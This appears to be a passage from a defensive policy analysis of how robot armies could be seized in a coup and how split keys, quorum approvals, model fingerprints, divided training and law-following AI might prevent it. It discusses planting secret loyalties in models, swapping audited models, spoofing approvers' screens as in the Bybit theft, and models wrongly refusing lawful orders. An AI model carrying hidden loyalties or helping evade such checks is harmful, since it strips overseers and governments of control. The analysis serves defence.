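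It is also doubtful that each participant's chance of exposing the plot is independent of the others'. Police who arrest one plotter can make that person name the rest, and one intercepted message may expose everybody. Plotters also lose their nerve for the same reasons at the same time, and a careless organiser is likely to recruit several unreliable people. If *p*, each person's chance of exposing the plot, is zero in half of all plots and 4% in the other half, the average is still 2%, but the chance of exposure falls from 70% to 46% for sixty people and from 10% to 9% for five. AI models that replace human helpers are even less independent of one another. A hundred copies of one model would probably all help or all refuse, so they count as roughly one participant.

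Nobody has measured *p*, the chance that any one conspirator exposes the plot, for coups. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it for other secrets from three exposed conspiracies, including the NSA surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. Popular Science's *How Many Co-Conspirators Can You Have Before Your Secret Leaks?* gives the result as 1 in 250,000 per conspirator per unit of time. The University of Oxford explains that Grimes deliberately overestimated how many people knew and how long they stayed silent, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, sixty plotters would have a 0.024% chance of exposure per unit of time, and cutting their number to five would hardly matter. Coup plotters probably leak far more often, because they risk execution and an informer can expect a reward.

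Governments discover many coup plots. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a database at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026. Of these, 472 succeeded, 408 failed and 281, nearly a quarter, were conspiracies that never reached an attempt. The true share is unknown because the database cannot include abandoned plots that nobody discovered, and because some governments invent plots to get rid of rivals.

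### Six hours' warning in Turkey

At 2.45 pm on 15 July 2016, a pilot warned Turkey's intelligence agency that plotters would kidnap its head, Hakan Fidan, at 3 am the next day, according to DW's *Questions abound, one year after Turkey's coup that wasn't*. Fidan alerted the General Staff. Security sources cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Intelligence failure in the coup attempt?* said that officials were still trying to confirm the report five hours later and had not wanted to disturb President Erdoğan on holiday.

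When Turkey's chief of staff sent an order to all units, the coup plotters realised they might soon be arrested. They started about six hours early instead of giving up, as Al-Monitor (2016) also reports. The Sofia Globe's *Turkey coup said to have started earlier than planned* (2016) suggests that the change may explain their poor coordination in Ankara and Istanbul. The attempt was over in 12 hours.

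The warning may therefore have damaged the plot even though the government responded slowly, because the plotters had to assemble people who expected to start in the middle of the night. Plotters with a stolen credential could issue their orders early with much less disruption, as long as the machines were charged and in place.

Plotters with stolen command credentials would not need to approach a pilot, or anyone else who flies or drives a machine, so a defence ministry would have to rely on computer records for warning, such as a new account or a login at an odd hour. These records help only if somebody understands them in time, and the SolarWinds intruders went undetected for more than a year.

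### Preparation, acceptance and recovery

In a takeover, the plotters prepare, the machines accept their orders, and the lawful side tries to recover control. Automation shortens the second stage the most.

On 24 February 2022, as Russian forces invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite internet modems across Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers used a badly configured remote-access device to enter the network that manages the modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Large numbers of modems dropped off the network over about 45 minutes, starting at around 4.15 am. Air Force Magazine reported that some of the users were in the Ukrainian military.

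Recovery took far longer. Viasat could repair some modems over the air, but it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by 30 March. Thousands of customers were still offline in May, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

Unlike the modem attackers, who only had to break things, a usurper needs working machines, which leaves defenders a way to regain control of them. Still, the case shows how quickly many devices will act on a command from the right part of a network. Preparation can take much longer. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine spent more than six months inside the networks of Ukraine's power companies before they opened the breakers.

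Robots save time mainly because nobody has to wake, brief or persuade them. They still have to travel once they have accepted an order. A ground robot moving at 10 kilometres an hour would need two hours to reach parliament from a depot 20 kilometres away, and soldiers in trucks would arrive sooner.

### One thousand machines and a stolen credential

Suppose a thief uses a general's credential to order all 1,000 of an army's ground robots to surround parliament. The general notices immediately, and the office that holds the root key revokes the credential. Within ten minutes, 700 robots receive the revocation and go back to obeying the lawful side. The other 300 are cut off from the main network, perhaps by a jammer, but can still hear the thief's own transmitter, so they keep obeying the thief until they reconnect.

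The 700 robots have travelled less than two kilometres by then, so few will have reached parliament. The thief would have a better chance on a day when the robots already surround the building, such as during a state visit.

If a thief starts with 300 robots cut off from the main network, and half of those remaining reconnect each hour, the thief has 150 after one hour, about 38 after three and about nine after five. A thief who keeps the jammer running may hold all 300. The thief could also order every robot to stop listening to the main network, unless the designers have made that order impossible.

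The ten minutes start only when somebody decides to revoke the credential. If it is stolen at midnight and the general is asleep until 2 am, the thief commands all 1,000 robots for two hours and ten minutes. If officials spend five hours confirming a report, as they did in Turkey, the robots may occupy parliament before the officials act.

Designers could make disconnected robots stop by default. To keep operating, each robot would need regular "continue" messages over the main network, signed with a key that the thief does not have. With a ten-minute limit, the thief's 300 isolated robots would all stop by 12.10 am.

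In war, an enemy could then halt robots just by jamming them. If half of the jammed robots reconnect each hour, as in the example, the number that halt depends on the time limit as follows.

| Time a robot may work without contact | Jammed robots that stop before reconnecting | Longest time a thief can use an isolated robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1 hour |
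| 6 hours | 1.6% | 6 hours |
| No limit | None | Until it reconnects |

A six-hour limit does the army little harm at the front, but it gives whoever stole the credentials about as long as martial law lasted in South Korea in 2024. A robot that stops under fire may also be lost for good, so even the 1.6% figure understates the harm.

Ukraine introduced a similar rule for communications during wartime. In February 2026 SpaceX, by agreement with Kyiv, began switching off every Starlink satellite terminal in Ukraine that was missing from a government register. Russian troops had been using smuggled terminals. A blanket shutdown was impossible because Ukraine's forces also depended on Starlink, as The Washington Times (2026) points out. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, explains that the register was meant to protect terminals that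 Ukrainian soldiers had activated unofficially.

Russian channels reported mass failures from the evening of 4 February, according to DroneXL (2026), which said frontline communications disintegrated within hours. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, dates the cut-off to 5 February and calls the effect a deterioration. Kolomychenko expected inconvenience but no collapse of command, because the Russians still had radios and fibre-optic cables. They were also trying to recruit Ukrainians to register terminals for them. Reports of Russian use had begun in 2024, so it took more than a year to decide on a cut-off that was then carried out in hours.

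### How long it takes to replace keys

The best military figures on how quickly compromised keys can be replaced come from an accident. On 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3E surveillance plane carrying secret keys collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan Island. The Intercept's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017) reproduces the Navy and NSA review. The United States replaced all but one of the keys within 15 hours of the landing.

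The exception was a worldwide GPS key, which took 11 days to replace because it had 250,000 users and nobody had replaced it globally before. Receivers used the key to check that GPS data was genuine, so China could in theory have used it to mislead them, though the Americans noticed no anomalies. Their main lesson was to distribute the next key in advance so that users could switch quickly.

An army of robots that are always online could probably replace its keys in less than 15 hours. But the Navy knew at once that the plane had landed in China, whereas a robot army might not notice that a thief had copied a key, because the original would still be in place.

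Companies that issue certificates have struggled to meet a 24-hour deadline for revocation. In July 2024 DigiCert found that it had left an underscore out of one of its checks on who controlled a website. It took five days to revoke 83,267 certificates (Rowley 2024, *DigiCert*). Some customers mistook its warning email for a scam, and most could not install replacements in time. One obtained a court order against revocation, and DigiCert also delayed because revoking the certificates would have affected critical infrastructure. Commanders whose robots were in combat would ask for similar exceptions.

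Withdrawing certificates that criminals use to sign malicious software takes even longer. The average delay between discovery and revocation is 171 days, according to *Code Signing*, a summary of research by Kim, Kwon and colleagues. Their paper *The Broken Shield* found that some computers kept trusting revoked certificates because the revocation notices did not reach them.

More recent results are mixed. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) examined 857 revoked certificates linked to malicious Mac software. Half were revoked within a day of issue, but the average was 161 days, and one associated with a North Korean hacking group lasted two years. These times are measured from issue, so they can't be compared directly with the 171 days.

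*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that issuers had revoked only 17.56% of 11,797 certificates used to sign malware. Security scanners first flagged programs signed with stolen keys an average of 66 days after signing. Issuers can no longer revoke about 39% of the remaining certificates, usually because the certificate they would need to sign the revocation notice has expired. An army could face the same problem if its robots kept accepting old software signatures after the office that could cancel them had lost its own key.

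Commercial issuers have less reason to hurry than a government facing a coup, but in all of these cases, revocation came much more than ten minutes after the theft. The example is realistic only for a force that has rehearsed the procedure and notices the theft immediately.

### What would slow a usurper down

Real armies use many kinds of equipment, so one stolen credential will not control all of it. Forethought replies that controlling a fraction of the force may be enough, because a few battalions have carried out successful coups by keeping other forces from intervening. Mixed equipment still makes a plot harder to keep secret, provided the separate fleets do not share administrators or suppliers. If each of five fleets requires five conspirators, and each conspirator has a 2% chance of exposing the plot, going from five conspirators to 25 raises the overall chance of exposure from about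 10% to 40%.

Robots also need charging and repair. If they run for eight hours on a charge and the technicians stop work, a thief who strikes at midnight has until 8 am. With 300 robots working in three shifts of 100, the thief would have 24 hours, twice as long as the Turkish attempt lasted. A technicians' strike is therefore more useful against a usurper who has to hold a country than against one who only needs to arrest a government overnight.

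The remaining soldiers may be able to fight the robots or switch them off by hand, much as Ukrainian crews manually restored power at the substations. Coordinating would be hard, however, because with robots surrounding parliament the coup would look as if it had already won, and each officer may wait for somebody else to move first. The soldiers would have one advantage over those in 1944 or 1991, since they would not have to fire on their colleagues.

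### More attempts, more successes or harder reversal?

The secrecy argument supports the claim that more plots would reach an attempt. In the 2% example, about 30 of 100 plots would escape exposure if each had sixty participants, compared with about 90 if each had five. If half of all attempts succeed in both cases, successful coups rise from 15 to 45, even if the plotters are no more skilled.

But automation may also reduce the number of plots, because fewer people could start one. Suppose each of 500 army officers has a 0.1% chance of starting a plot in a given year, and automation replaces them with 20 administrators and executives who each have a 1% chance. The expected number of plots falls from one every two years to one every five. With the exposure rates above, attempts would still rise slightly, from about 0.15 to 0.18 a year. These figures are invented, and small changes to them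 would reverse the result.

The case for a higher success rate is weaker. Fast machines leave opponents less time to organise, but they also let the lawful side recover most of the force quickly if it can still revoke credentials. Capozza's point about human coups also applies here. If coups become easier, plotters may attempt riskier ones, leaving the success rate unchanged.

Whether automation makes a coup harder to reverse depends on what the usurper has captured. If it is only a general's credential, the coup may be easier to undo than a human one, because the government could win back 700 robots in ten minutes with a single message, which it could not do with 700 soldiers. But a usurper who has the root key or the training pipeline can make the robots reject every such message, and they will not change sides when the public or the rest of the army does. There is a strong argument that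 such a coup is harder to reverse than a human one, at least until the batteries run out or people reach the machines.

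## Dividing control so that no single holder can seize it

One way to keep a usurper from getting the root key is to split it so that nobody holds it alone. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons works similarly, but it fails if either person is missing. A method from 1979 avoids this by letting any three of five people act, or any six of eleven.

### Splitting a key into shares

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys, because for every group of five there must be a lock that none of them can open.

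Shamir's alternative hides the secret in a curve. Three points are enough to fix a parabola, but many different parabolas pass through any two points. To let any three of five officials recover a key *D*, a computer picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and forms

*q*(*x*) = *D* + *ax* + *bx*².

The computer gives the first official *q*(1), the second *q*(2) and so on, then erases its own copy. Any three officials can use their shares to work out the curve *q* and read off *q*(0), which is the key. The computer does all the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so two officials cannot narrow down the key from the size of their shares.

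In a small example with the prime 17, a key of 7 and the curve 7 + 5*x* + *x*² give the five shares 13, 4, 14, 9 and 6. The first three officials calculate 3 × 13 − 3 × 4 + 14 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7, the key, when divided by 17. The first two officials alone learn nothing about the key, because every value from 0 to 16 fits their shares equally well. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so guessing is infeasible.

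The officials can replace their shares without changing the key, by drawing a new curve that starts from the same *D*. A thief who has two old shares and one new one cannot combine them. But three old shares still reveal the key, so if three former officials have kept theirs, the army needs a new key.

A divided key is vulnerable when the officials combine their shares to use it. In one of Shamir's examples, a company's executives each carry a card, and any three cards let a device rebuild the company's signing key, sign a cheque and then destroy the key. The device briefly holds the whole key, so anyone who had tampered with the device could copy the key and sign from then on without any executive's consent.

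Separate signatures avoid this risk. Each of the five officials has their own private key, and a robot obeys only if three of them have validly signed the same order. There is no common key to steal. The robots can also record who approved an order, and the army can revoke one official's key without affecting the other four. The robots do need an up-to-date list of the officials, and whoever controls that list can choose the quorum. Separate signatures suit daily orders, while secret sharing suits the backup copy of a root key that people rarely use. (Newer methods, called threshold signatures, let several people produce one signature without ever assembling the key.)

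### How many approvals to require

Suppose that a usurper has a 10% chance of bribing, tricking or coercing each of the five officials, and that each has a 20% chance of being unreachable when a genuine order is urgent. If these risks are independent, the chance that the usurper gets at least three approvals is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

If each official has a 20% chance of being unreachable, the same formula gives a 5.8% chance that at least three are unreachable, which locks everyone out of the force. Other thresholds give very different results.

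| Approvals needed from five officials | Chance that a usurper gets enough | Chance that the force is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

A single official would give a 10% chance of takeover and a 20% chance of lockout, so requiring three of five officials is better on both counts. It is less good at making sure that the robots defend the government. Plotters with human soldiers may only need the robots to stay parked, and unreachable officials can help them as much as corrupt ones. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least three of the five are corrupt or unreachable is about 14%.

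These figures all assume that the risks are independent. Suppose half of each official's 10% risk comes from a superior who appointed all five and can give them orders. The usurper's chance of getting three approvals then rises from 0.9% to about 5%, and adding more officials under the same superior would hardly reduce it. An organisation can also make itself vulnerable to one person by allotting shares unevenly. Shamir describes a company whose ordinary executives get one share each, while the president gets three, enough to sign alone.

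### Three genuine approvals for a theft

On 21 February 2025 thieves took $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, even though its transfers required approval from several employees. The thieves got those approvals by changing what the employees saw on their screens, so they did not need to steal the employees' keys.

Bybit approved transfers through software from another company, Safe{Wallet}. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes how attackers tricked one of that company's developers earlier in February and took over his computer. They stole temporary credentials that let them skip the usual second login check, and they worked during his normal hours to avoid notice. According to Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, they probably added malicious code to the approval page on 19 February.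 The code acted only on transfers from Bybit or one other address. Investigators found it in files saved on the computers of all three people who approved the fraudulent transfer.

The three signers saw what looked like a routine transfer from offline storage to an online wallet, but the data they signed gave the attackers control of the funds. Andrew Fierman of the analysis company Chainalysis explained in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that each signer had a separate hardware device for signing, but they approved the transfer without checking its full details on those devices. Bybit's AI system for flagging suspicious withdrawals did not stop the theft either. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers. Investigators later recovered or froze $40 million, less than 3% of the loss.

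If generals approve orders on screens that all run the same software, an attacker who corrupts that software could deceive every one of them. They might see an order to guard a bridge and sign one to surround parliament. If the attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting the software, requiring more signatures does not reduce that chance.

A second device from another supplier would help if it displayed exactly what it was about to sign in a form that a tired general can judge, such as a map with the number of robots and their rules for opening fire. Many signing devices show a long string of characters instead. Even a good display would not protect against a false report that gunmen have seized parliament, because generals who believed the report would knowingly approve the order to surround it.

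### The internet's root key

The domain name system is the internet's directory. It translates a name, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical address of the right computer. Digital signatures protect the directory against forgery, and they form a chain that leads back to one root key, much as an army's credentials would. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates the system, usually brings people together four times a year to use the key, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. (IANA is the part of ICANN's operations that looks after the root.)

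The key stays inside special hardware that works only after three of seven outside officers supply their smartcards. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires that these officers have no affiliation with ICANN, with the ICANN subsidiary that operates the key, or with Verisign, which maintains the root directory. Outsiders also hold seven shares of another key, which protects the backups, and five shares are needed to recover that key. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

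A smartcard holder cannot take a card home and use it, because the card stays in a locked box inside a safe. The holder keeps the metal key to the box, but other people open the safe. All the smartcards have the same PIN, which IANA prints in its public policy, so security depends on the safes and the people watching. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists an administrator who follows a script, a witness who records any departure from it, and an outside auditor. The organisers try to bring a fourth officer in case one of the three cannot take part. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a keyholder describes checking the seals and serial numbers on tamper-evident bags.

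Even so, a faulty safe locked the organisers out in 2020. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced that routine maintenance had revealed the fault on 11 February, the day before a planned ceremony in California. A locksmith had to drill the safe open. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) recounts that the job was supposed to take a few hours but took two days, and that the ceremony went ahead on the evening of 15 February. The internet was unaffected because earlier ceremonies had produced signatures in advance.

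Two months later the pandemic kept the outside officers at home. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that, with its board's approval, the officers' items went to different ICANN employees near Los Angeles, and only seven people attended in person. The officers watched remotely, and the public could watch online. The participants produced nine months of signatures instead of three so nobody would have to travel again that year. The response was sensible and there is no sign that anyone misused it, but ICANN's own staff temporarily held items that the rules normally bar them from holding. A president facing a real or invented emergency could ask for a similar exception, so the protection a quorum gives also depends on who can suspend it.

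Replacing the key is slow. ICANN's staff and officers generated the current key in April 2024, but it did not come into use until 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that the change went as planned, although ICANN was investigating reported effects on some systems. The old key remains valid until it is revoked, which is planned for January 2027.

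The ceremonies show that a quorum of outsiders can protect a root key for years. The method suits an army's root key better than its orders, because a ceremony has a script, at least 30 days' notice and a predictable result that witnesses can check. People certifying a new commander could work in much the same way, but officers approving a response to an attack could not.

### Dividing command, suppliers and training

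Forethought's 2025 report proposes dividing control over the machines as well as the keys. In one version, each junior officer commands a small group of robots, so a general who wants a large force has to persuade several human subordinates. In another, a large group of robots acts together but needs approval from several people, and bigger changes of objective require more approvals. A court might also be able to veto an unlawful order.

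The limit on each officer's share is hard to set. If ten officers command 100 robots each, any three of them together control 300, and sixty soldiers were enough for a coup in Dahomey. Equal shares may also give officers unequal power, because the 100 robots nearest parliament are more useful to a usurper than 900 on a distant border. Designers would do better to limit how many robots one person can send into the capital, whatever unit the robots belong to.

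Forethought more tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home and leaving human soldiers, who can refuse orders, to handle domestic revolts. A ban on firing would not stop robots from blockading a parliament.

Buying robots from several manufacturers reduces the damage that one disloyal supplier can do. Forethought points out that this protection disappears if all the manufacturers use one AI company's models to design or pilot their machines. An army would therefore have to ask its suppliers who owns them and which models they use. With several manufacturers, it would also have to pay for more spare parts, training and testing, and might have to accept that some robots are worse than others.

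Forethought wants AI companies to divide training among different teams. One could write the document that describes how the model should behave, another could turn it into training examples, and a third could run the training. Several people would review all the code. Someone on one team would find it harder to plant a secret loyalty in the model, though Forethought accepts that two people might conspire. If AI systems take over most of the work, a different human team would still have to control each stage, because otherwise one executive could instruct the AI systems at every stage.

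A fingerprint of the model's weights can show whether anyone has changed the model after training. A computer runs the whole file through a hash function, which produces a short number that serves as the fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly make a different model with the same fingerprint. The company stores the fingerprint in several places, and the army later compares it with the fingerprint of the model in each robot.

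The comparison proves only that the file is the same. If somebody planted a loyalty during training, the disloyal model will still match its fingerprint. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the robot's standing instructions, so those need one too. And a corrupted robot could report the old fingerprint while running a new model, unless a separate chip does the measuring. Fingerprints are still worth having, because swapping models may be the easiest attack. Forethought observes in its January 2026 research note that an insider who can replace an audited model with an unaudited one doesn't need to poison any data.

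These rules are hardest to enforce on senior executives, who can usually order exceptions. Forethought recommends that nobody, however senior, should be able to use a model without safeguards unless several people agree and the system logs the use. Outside auditors should see the training data, the code and its history, and AI systems should alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. Companies have reasons to resist these checks, which slow down research and produce logs that a court could demand as evidence against them. Logs are also less useful once a model commands weapons, because a single disloyal act could cause a catastrophe before a reviewer found it.

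### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

A soldier who drags a lawmaker out of parliament may face trial, but that threat works poorly on software and on leaders who expect to control the courts afterwards. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should therefore build AI agents to obey the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their principals loyally and break the law when it helps. In their view, the law could place duties directly on AI agents without treating them as people with rights. They are especially concerned about governments, whose officials can hold coercive power and may be immune from some lawsuits. A president can also offer soldiers a pardon in advance, but this would make no difference to a machine that does not act out of fear of prison.

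In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic observes that people who seize power illegitimately have traditionally needed "many hands", and it asks Claude to refuse to be one of them, even if Anthropic makes the request. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military or political control is one of the few things the constitution rules out absolutely.

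However, Anthropic also asks Claude not to use sabotage or deception to resist legitimate oversight, since the model's values might be wrong. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authority, it should stop helping but not fight back. This is reasonable for a system that nobody can fully verify, but if the model refused to cooperate with a usurper who had captured the training pipeline, the usurper could retrain it until it did. The constitution applies to models for general use, so a specialised military model might follow different rules.

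A 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ruled out using the company's models to erode participation in civic processes. The October 2026 version organises its rules around five values, including human agency and minimising harm. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and it treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want. In a headquarters, the people giving instructions may be the plotters, so preventing a model from helping them would depend mostly on those boundaries. Neither document proves how a model would behave if a head of state invoked emergency powers.

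Refusals would also create a practical problem. If an army issued 10,000 orders a year, one of them unlawful, and its machines judged 99% of orders correctly, they would wrongly refuse about 100 lawful orders to catch the unlawful one. Commanders would soon ask for an override, and a usurper who obtained it could give the unlawful order anyway.

### Who settles the law, and who can change the rule?

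A machine can follow the law only if somebody or something decides what the law means. Forethought considers three possibilities and finds a danger in each. Machines could try to infer what the people who wrote a rule intended, but this would give those people great power, since they might have had intentions that no other reader could see. Machines could defer to a court or committee, but its members could then declare themselves the government and have an army to enforce the ruling. Or machines could interpret the text themselves, but then someone might find a loophole.

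People today would ignore a sufficiently absurd ruling from a human judge, so judges do not have the committee's power. Forethought suggests that machines could instead predict what a committee would say if its members were sane and acting in good faith. It concedes that this is less well defined, and recommends testing models on a huge number of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

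A court that could only veto orders would be much less dangerous, because it could stop robots but not send them anywhere. Plotters who captured it could keep the robots parked, but they could not run the country through the court alone. A bigger problem is that a court may act too slowly. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule on President Yoon's martial law, which parliament had voted down within hours. A workable rule might keep robots away from parliament unless both a court and parliament's leaders agree, and leave immediate emergencies there to human police.

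Any rule for dividing control needs someone who can correct it, and that person may be the best target. A quorum of five judges and generals offers little protection if one administrator can edit the list of members. Changing the list should require at least as many approvals as giving an order. Designers could also let removals take effect at once but delay additions by 30 days. The army could then shut out a traitor immediately, but a president who removed three opponents would have to wait 30 days to replace them with allies. With only two approvers left, nobody could command the robots during that time, which is dangerous in a war but better than giving a usurper control of them.

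Anthropic and OpenAI can each revise the documents that set their models' rules and train new models on the revised versions. An army that relies on a model's refusals would therefore need a say in later versions of the model, and would have to prevent the president from using that say to weaken the refusals.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies let outsiders look more closely at their work in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

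A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

This partly provides the audits that Forethought wanted. An executive who planned to plant a secret loyalty would have to hide it from people whose salaries the company does not control. But unlike bank examiners, the assessors have no legal power to demand records or stop a release, and they have access because the companies agreed to it. A narrow scope could leave out the training of a military model, and secrecy laws might keep the assessors away from it altogether. METR also works at both companies, so a method that misses a hidden loyalty at one could miss one at the other.

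METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A loyalty that an expert had deliberately hidden in a model would be harder to find.

### Four usurpers

The safeguards work against some usurpers much better than others. The table assumes an army that has adopted each one competently.

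| Safeguard | Thief | Administrator | Executive at an AI supplier | Sitting head of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by three of five | Strong, unless the approvers share a screen | Weak if the administrator can edit the list | Weak if the company makes the approval software | Weak if the president can replace the approvers |
| Command divided by place | Limits the loss to one area | Weak if one team runs every area | Little use if all areas use one model | Useful if the commanders are hard to dismiss |
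| Several AI suppliers | Some use, if the software differs | Some use, if each has its own administrators | Strong, unless the models share an origin | Weak, since all can receive the same demand |
| Separate training teams and fingerprints | Exposes a swapped model | Exposes a swapped model | Useful if the executive cannot override the teams | No use against an openly ordered loyalty |
| Logs and outside assessors | Often too slow | Useful if the logs are out of reach | Useful if the assessors can publish | Weak if the president can classify the findings |
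| Machines that refuse unlawful orders | Useful if the order is plainly unlawful | Weak if the administrator can change the instructions | Weak if the executive controls training | Useful if the order is plainly unlawful |

A thief who has stolen one general's key and wants robots to surround parliament still needs two more keys. The thief would do better to alter what the other key holders see on their screens, as the Bybit thieves did, so that they approve the order without realizing it. Independent displays would prevent much of this deception. Even if some robots moved, the thief would have trouble keeping control of them, because the remaining officials can revoke the stolen key.

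An administrator seeking control would try to bypass the real generals by registering three invented ones. If changes to the list of generals require a quorum and a delay, others can see the attempt before it takes effect. The administrator might then look for a maintenance mode that skips the approval check. Armies will want such a mode for repairs, but they could build it so that a robot in maintenance cannot fire or move under its own power.

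A supplier's executives can work on a model for months before the army buys it, and they may understand it better than any auditor. The best protection is to buy from several suppliers, provided that one supplier's robots can still defend parliament when another's do not. An executive might respond by buying a rival supplier. The government can forbid the merger, but it has to notice that the merger would put two separate parts of its army under one person's influence.

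A sitting head of state can try to change the safeguards instead of evading them. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order, all in one evening. A president who could replace military approvers that quickly would only need to keep replacing them until three agreed.

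Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract by itself, and other powerful people may defend checks that protect them. Safeguards that take little time and money are also harder to abolish on the pretext of efficiency. Finally, some leaders may plan a coup only if an easy opportunity arises. This last reason is a plausible guess about character, and relying on contracts is optimistic where the government can threaten to seize the company.

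Approvers would be a stronger check if the president could not dismiss them. Forethought suggests that the legislature might have to approve senior appointments and removals in any centralised AI project, and an army could apply the same rule to the people who hold its keys. Under that rule, Nixon would have had to persuade Congress to remove each official who refused his order. The rule offers much less protection where the president's party controls the legislature and has chosen the judges. Such a president could obtain every signature lawfully, and robots designed to follow the law would have no legal grounds to refuse.
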